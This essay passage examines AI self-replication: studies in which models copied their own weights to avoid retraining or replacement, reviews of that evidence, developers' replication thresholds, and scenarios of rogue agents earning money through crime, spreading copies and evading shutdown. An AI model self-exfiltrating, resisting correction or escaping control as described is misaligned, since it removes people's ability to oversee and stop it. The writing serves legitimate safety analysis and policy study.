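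Some of the conclusions rest on very small differences. When the researchers forbade the agents to use the group's resources, the number of trials in which OpenAI's o4-mini copied fell from nine to two. When they added that failure would lead to its shutdown, it copied in three. One extra trial in ten is weak evidence that a threat makes a model disregard its limits. The paper also says the Claude models stopped completely when copying was forbidden. Its results show this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Claude Sonnet 4 still copied in all ten trials, which is more worrying than the effect of the threat on o4-mini.

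Other experiments came closer to a real attempt to escape. Air and colleagues cite one in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity, the model copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Air and colleagues also mention models that sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that a new model would replace them. In both cases, the researchers had created an unusual situation and made copying an obvious way to escape it.

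The AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests, even as models became more capable. This suggests that current models rarely try without a strong reason. A low rate gives less protection when a company runs as many agents as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. At a rate of 0.5%, about 50 of 10,000 agents in the same situation would try.

People who want to spread an AI worm would not need a model with a propensity to replicate, because they could put that goal in its instructions. Air and colleagues consider this deliberate use the nearer danger, since a rogue model would first have to obtain its own weights. Morris's worm had no such propensity either, and spread after one student released it.

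### How good is the evidence?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including deception and self-preservation. Three reviewers rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered enough of it, and had findings that would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six properties, "weakly implausible" for one, and "speculative" for autonomous replication.

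That verdict rests on only two studies. The review counted Fudan's test of 32 systems as evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench as evidence against it. It gave both a reasonable score for measuring the right thing and a warning on the other two questions. Under the review's rules, a property with one weak result in each direction counts as speculative.

The two studies conflict less than the label suggests. The Fudan study found that some systems could install a copy of themselves when they already had access. RepliBench found that models could do many parts of self-replication but not all of it. Both findings can be true, and the review calls them complementary. Under the rules, "speculative" also applies to evidence of very poor quality, which describes neither study.

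Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so their review includes no tests from 2026. Palisade's results would probably favour a rating of "weakly plausible", because they include the break-in and the chain of copies that the reviewers found missing. A higher rating would be unlikely, because Palisade planted the weaknesses and arranged the targets in advance, and the review marks down tests with such artificial conditions.

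Safety may limit how good this evidence can get. The most realistic test would be to release a replicator onto the open internet and see whether it spread, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues point out that weak evidence about the most dangerous abilities may reflect what researchers can safely test rather than what the systems can do.

### What the copies still take from people

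In the NASA team's terms, an open model with its programs and instructions comes close to information closure, since it could direct its own copying. It has no matter or energy closure. Each copy takes over a chip that people have already made and does not produce a new one.

The supply of suitable computers therefore limits the size of an outbreak. Suppose 10,000 servers had the right chips and a weakness that an agent could find. If every copy made another in 54 minutes, the average time in Palisade's chain, one agent and its copies could fill them all in about 12 hours, long before the median business noticed an intruder. After that, the population could grow only as fast as people installed more vulnerable servers.

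An agent could also rent computers instead of stealing them, if it could get past the identity checks. Qwen3.6-27B needs a single chip, which Air and colleagues say rents for $1 to $2 an hour. An agent that earned $4 an hour and paid $2 in rent could pay for one more copy. But it would have to bid against everyone else who wants chips. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Clark summarises, expects rents to rise as AI gets better. He thinks an H100 that could do the work of a good software engineer should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. An agent that was no better than its competitors would then have little money left after rent to pay for copies.

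Electricity gives people another way to control self-copying software. Two H100s running at full power use about 1.4 kilowatts, like a small electric heater left on all the time. The owner may notice the power bill, or that the chips are busy when nobody is using them. Fifteen television boxes in fifteen different homes use far less electricity, so their owners would have little reason to check.

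A worm needs networks to reach new machines, and a copy spread across many devices also needs them to run. In 1988, many institutions disconnected their computers from the internet until they had removed the Morris worm. Few hospitals, banks or shops could now stay offline for several days.

Software cannot repair a fan, a power supply or a cut cable. If a tenth of the infected servers broke down each year and nobody replaced them, about a third would be left after ten years. The real decline would be much faster, because power stations and network exchanges also need people to run and repair them.

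A replicator's dependence on people protects them only if they can stop supplying it without stopping everything else. People would stop delivering acetylene to a runaway nanofactory, but they will keep the world's computers running for their own work, and a worm benefits from the same electricity and repairs. Defenders have to find the infected machines and clean them one by one, which may be impossible for cheap devices. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one.

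## 2023–2026: Self-replication and autonomy as thresholds in AI safety policy

A worm that has spread to millions of cheap devices may be impossible to remove, so some AI developers have tried to act before a model can become one. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require new safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included autonomous replication in their first policies, published between September 2023 and May 2024. By the spring of 2025, none of the three still used it as a separate trigger.

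### How a threshold works

A threshold needs a test, a trigger level and a safeguard. Anthropic (2023) set out all three for replication in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Testers give a model a list of tasks that an agent would have to do to gather resources and survive in the real world. They may first improve the model, as long as this costs less than 1% of the original training.
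2. A model that succeeds at 50% of the tasks overall counts as showing early signs of self-replication.
3. Anthropic must then protect the weights so well that criminals are unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. If it cannot, it pauses training.

The safeguard addresses theft because some dangers come from merely possessing a model, which a thief could run without restrictions. Anthropic also mentioned the possibility of a model escaping by itself during internal use.

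The trigger level was low. The tests assumed that nobody would try to stop the model, which Anthropic acknowledged "limits the risk significantly". A model could score 50% on them and still not survive a day on the real internet, because companies close suspicious accounts.

Testers can also underestimate a model. To address this, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The company had to fully test a model when it had four times the effective compute of the last one tested, or after six months of other improvements. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms.

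### Why Anthropic dropped its replication threshold

The 2024 version also turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint", defined as the ability to do a wide range of programming jobs that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching it would lead to more tests and faster preparation, but not automatically to stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold partly as a placeholder while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer believed replication at that level called for the stronger safeguards.

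The checkpoint covers replication only indirectly. A model that can't complete an eight-hour programming job may still replicate if someone supplies the difficult parts as ready-made tools. For the 2026 worm, researchers supplied the copying step this way.

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research because models that speed up AI development could cause advances too fast for anyone to evaluate. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set two levels for this threshold. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher would need the same protection against theft as before, plus a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals. A model that dramatically sped up AI progress would need protection against theft by states.

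On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first level, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table of four thresholds, none of them for replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns opportunities for AI systems to commit serious sabotage, and one concerns automated research in fields such as AI, energy and robotics.

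The consequences of crossing a threshold also changed. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and Anthropic does not promise to take the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

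Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests often leave a "zone of ambiguity", where nobody can show that a model is either safe or dangerous, and this makes it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some safeguards might also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, called its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

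The argument about competitors applies fairly well to replication, since one careful developer cannot stop a worm that runs on somebody else's model. But every developer could use that argument as a reason to wait for the others. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though companies that keep their work secret will rarely have such evidence about each other.

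The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) renames the sabotage row "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The row covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and deceive. For now, Anthropic expects it to apply mostly inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of its successors. The developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage, and can use evidence about propensity as well as capability. An agent could cross this threshold without being able to copy itself to another computer.

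The research threshold is now met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation. If systems normally improved ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and algorithms, doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. In July Anthropic clarified that the second condition would not apply if automation only made up for a slowdown from other causes.

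Anthropic still studies replication, as its experiments with television boxes show. But under the July policy, success in such a test would not by itself require a new safeguard.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including autonomy. A model would be critical in autonomy if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction and support itself financially. It would also be critical if it could steal its own weights or do AI research without any help. OpenAI would not develop a model further while it was rated critical. Its stated reason was that autonomy would let people carry out large-scale misuse that adapts to obstacles and evades attempts to shut it down.

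OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement became "tracked" categories with trigger levels. Autonomous replication became a "research" category, which OpenAI would study without setting a trigger level.

OpenAI's stated reason was that the research categories did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability meets them only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

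By this standard, a million copies of an agent that sends spam would probably not be severe enough, because copying only multiplies the harm a single agent does. Replication fits the last criterion better than most capabilities, since an agent with copies in many places may be impossible to recall. OpenAI also excluded from the replication category anything an agent does with skills from a tracked category, so an agent that spread by breaking into computers would fall under cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it may mean that nobody tests whether one agent can hack, copy itself and pay its own expenses.

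The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new structure more sensible and welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company. It objects that the framework does not specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

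Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a "critical capability level" for autonomy. A model would reach this level if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. DeepMind removed the level in the February 2025 version and did not explain why in its announcement, which covered security, deployment procedures and deceptive models. The new version kept levels for AI research, which DeepMind feared could let anyone with enough computing power quickly reach every other dangerous capability. It also added levels for models that understand their situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control.

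| Developer | Replication in the first policy | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% success on a list of tasks requires stronger security | Part of a wider checkpoint from October 2024; no row in the 2026 table |
| OpenAI | Surviving and replicating in the wild is "critical" and stops development | Research category without a trigger level from April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Running more copies on rented hardware is a critical capability level | Absent from February 2025 |

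### Rules from Beijing, Brussels and Shanghai

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, took a stricter position. They signed a statement of red lines, one of which is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it would also prohibit fully automated AI research.

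The word "assistance" means that a system is permitted if, like the blacksmith's tools, it needs people to supply something essential. "Approval" is harder to apply, because one person could approve a million copies with a single instruction. The statement has no test or penalty, and Palisade arguably violated it by leaving a Qwen agent to copy itself unattended.

Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) lists models making copies of themselves or training other models among the risks that the most capable general-purpose models might pose. A recital explains a law and creates no duties, but the Act's articles require the companies behind these models to assess and reduce such risks. A company must therefore consider the risk from its model's ability to copy itself, though it may conclude that the ability is harmless.

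The law also affects what companies publish. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of its safety practices, to meet the EU's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory came closest to a working threshold for replication. The framework it published in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI has a yellow line for early warnings and a red line for intolerable risk. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, developers can release a model as usual and monitor it. Between the two lines, they must strengthen safeguards and control its release. Above the red line, they must suspend development, release or both. Assessors consider the model's abilities, the source of the threat and the setting in which people use the model.

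When the laboratory applied the framework that month, most models were in the green zone for self-replication and some reasoning models were in the yellow. None crossed a red line in any category. Zhang and colleagues at the same laboratory later reported a tendency towards uncontrolled replication in more than half of the models they tested. The two results are hard to compare because the models and situations differed, but they suggest that a model's zone depends a good deal on which test the assessors choose.

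### METR's rogue replication scenario

A threshold for replication makes sense only if there is a believable route from copying to catastrophe. Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, the group behind the first replication tests, described one in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). A "rogue" agent in their sense is one that no person controls. The scenario goes roughly like this:

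1. **Getting loose.** Somebody steals or publishes the weights of a capable model and starts agents that answer to nobody, or a model copies out its own weights.
2. **Growing.** The agents earn money, probably through crime, and spend it on chips to run more copies.
3. **Surviving.** They spread across many hidden groups of computers, so that the authorities cannot shut them all down at once.
4. **Causing harm.** The population becomes large enough for major cyberattacks or other attacks that a few agents could not carry out.

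The second step is easier to judge with numbers. One crime the METR researchers considered is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and persuades an employee to transfer money. The FBI recorded losses of about $2.9 billion from it in 2023. If rogue agents took 5% of that, they would receive about $145 million a year. Renting an H100 at $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year, so the money could rent some 8,000 chips, about 200 times the computing power Anthropic estimated for a worm in a network like Kimwolf.

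The researchers found no decisive barrier to agents growing into a large population that would be hard to shut down. METR still decided not to prioritize the scenario, though it considered many of the abilities involved worth testing.

Researchers disagree about whether rogue agents could get the chips. Some think governments could fairly easily stop the agents from paying for computers, even if they could not prevent the agents' crimes. Others doubt this, because so many legitimate customers buy or rent servers with eight H100s. Such a server has 640 gigabytes of graphics memory, which is too little to run the largest open models uncompressed. An agent based on one of these models would have to use a compressed version or link several servers, and customers who link servers are fewer and easier to check.

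### The case for watching something else

Critics of replication thresholds accept that agents may learn to copy themselves, but argue that a model able to do real damage by copying itself would probably have caused a worse problem first.

They worry most about automated AI research. A model that could evade every government while running a criminal business would probably also be a good AI researcher, and its developer would have far more computing power than any escaped model. A leading company's data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, compared with eight thousand rented ones. If AI systems there sped up their own development, they could become much more capable before a rogue population had grown large.

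Misuse might also come earlier because a criminal can do the parts that an agent finds difficult. An agent that writes convincing messages but cannot open a bank account can do little with that skill on its own, but it is very useful to a fraudster who can open the account.

An agent needs even less to do harm inside its developer's own systems. It already has chips, electricity, passwords and a copy of its own weights, or access to people who have them. An agent that escapes loses most of these and has to compete with everybody else for computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without replicating. Anthropic's row about misaligned systems may therefore cover more of the near-term danger than its old replication threshold did.

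These are good reasons to have other thresholds, but weaker reasons to have none for replication. The research threshold cannot replace one for replication, because models may be able to copy themselves before they can automate research, contrary to what the critics expect. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from one computer to the next in Palisade's test, but it is nowhere near able to replace a company's research staff. Such a model might never reach step four of METR's scenario, but it could still cause an outbreak that nobody can fully clean up.

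Controls inside a company also do nothing about models that anyone can download, because a developer can switch off an agent on its own servers but cannot recall weights it has published. A replication test would therefore be most useful just before a developer publishes weights. The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for their own closed models do not bind developers who publish theirs.

Replication is also relatively easy to measure, because a copy either runs and answers or it doesn't. By contrast, Anthropic has struggled to define "dramatic acceleration" and revised the definition twice between February and July 2026. A clear result can still be a poor measure of danger if the test is too easy, as Fudan's was, but a more realistic test would fix that.

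### Agents that pay their own way

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes four levels through which agents could gradually become independent. It defines a self-sovereign agent as one that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without ongoing human involvement.

| Level | What it adds | How people could stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Uses software tools over many steps, at a person's expense | End the program or cancel its passwords |
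| 2. Economically self-sustained | Earns at least what it spends | Close its account or shut down its host computer |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Starts copies on other computers and passes on its memory and keys | Remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Tests and installs changes to its own methods and code | Keep up with its changing tactics as well |

The condition for level 2 is

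expected income ≥ cost of running the model + tools + servers + payment fees + failed attempts

Qu and colleagues give two figures that suggest how close agents might be to supporting themselves financially. One person reported that an agent had earned about $200 in a week by writing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a cheap model costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. That would leave $32 for everything else, which a few failed attempts could use up. One user's report is also poor evidence of what agents usually earn. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, the best agents completed only 2.5% of the projects, though newer models probably do better.

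The money would go into a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone who holds its secret key can use without proving who they are. Some companies already sell computing power and access to language models for cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues suggest that courts could freeze an agent's funds, but they note that nobody can disable such a wallet at the level of the payment system. In practice, a court would have to order the companies the agent pays to refuse its money.

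At level 3, new copies must start faster than people remove existing ones. The agent must also spread its copies over several companies and countries, so that no single company can close every copy's account.

Qu and colleagues consider three ways for copies to handle money. The copies could share one wallet with the developer, who could then stop them by emptying it. Each copy could have its own wallet, which would give the developer no control over the copies and no profit. Or the copies could pay part of their surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. The researchers expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, and a shared wallet would be fairly easy to control.

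The paper predicts that containment will become harder at each level because there will be fewer places where one person can stop the agent. By level 4, an agent may respond to a blocked tactic by trying another. The person who released it may also have lost interest or disappeared, leaving courts with nobody to hold responsible. Even at level 4, the agents in the paper keep the goals their developers gave them, so they need a great deal of operational autonomy but no ability to set their own goals.

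The levels do not have to come in this order. The Morris worm copied itself from computer to computer without earning money, so it had much of level 3 without level 2. A regulator who waited for agents to become profitable before considering self-replication would miss any agent that runs on stolen computing power.

Developers might prefer agents they can control, but Qu and colleagues argue that an agent that does not depend on one company is also safer from account closures and so may earn more. They add that an agent needs to be profitable only at some narrow kind of work. In reply to the objection that cloud companies and governments will stop such agents, they say that central control "affects prevalence, not existence" and that even a few agents could do disproportionate damage, as early computer viruses did.

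The concession in that last exchange is significant because the risk from a replicator depends mostly on its prevalence, and people already control computer worms by removing copies faster than they spread. The paper itself proposes measures that would help with this, including watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power and requiring customers to prove they are human.

### Do the steps add up?

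Both the levels of self-sovereignty and METR's scenario treat danger as a series of steps. This can make a catastrophe look extremely unlikely. Suppose harm needs five capabilities, a model has a probability of 0.2 of having each, and they are independent of one another. The probability that it has all five is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about one in 3,000. These numbers are only an illustration, and everything depends on the assumption of independence. If one general skill supplies four of the five together, the model needs only that skill and the fifth capability:

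0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The risk is now one in 25, which is 125 times higher, although each capability on its own is exactly as likely as before.

The capabilities grey goo would need are mostly separate engineering problems. Making a shell that keeps out water, for example, does little to help build a metabolism that digests leaves. The capabilities self-replicating software would need are more closely related. Finding a security weakness, setting up a server, earning money and getting round an obstacle all rely on reasoning and writing code, so a better model tends to improve at all four. A fifth capability could be access to weights that the agent can copy, which depends less on the agent's skill than on how well a company guards its files.

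People can supply that missing item. A developer can give it to everyone by publishing a model's weights, and a thief can give it to whoever gets the stolen file. If someone is certain to supply it, the probability in the second case rises from 0.04 to 0.2. If there is only a 50% chance that an accomplice will, the probability of having the fifth item from either source is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the overall risk is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The accomplice may not know what they are helping. Qu and colleagues mention a website where AI agents already hire people for physical jobs, and an agent could pay someone to pass an identity check.

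The order of the steps also matters. The next table again uses five independent capabilities and shows what happens as a model acquires them for certain, one at a time, while each of the others still has a probability of 0.2.

| Capabilities the model certainly has | Probability of all five | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00032 | |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.00128 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0064 |
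| 3 | 0.04 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 |

The last capability adds 625 times as much risk as the first, even though all five are equally necessary. A policy that weighted them equally would be too strict at the beginning and far too lax at the end. People who judge by experience could also underestimate the risk, because a model may gain four capabilities with hardly any visible harm and then become dangerous with a fifth that looks minor.

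Multiplying across capabilities is right only if the harm requires all of them. The ability to break into computers is dangerous by itself, so it deserves its own threshold whether or not the agent can pay for a server. To measure the combined danger, testers could give a model whatever it lacks and see how far it gets. Palisade came close to this when it planted a weakness in each target and gave Claude model weights to copy. If a model needs only one item from outside to complete the whole sequence, its safety depends on how easily somebody could provide that item.
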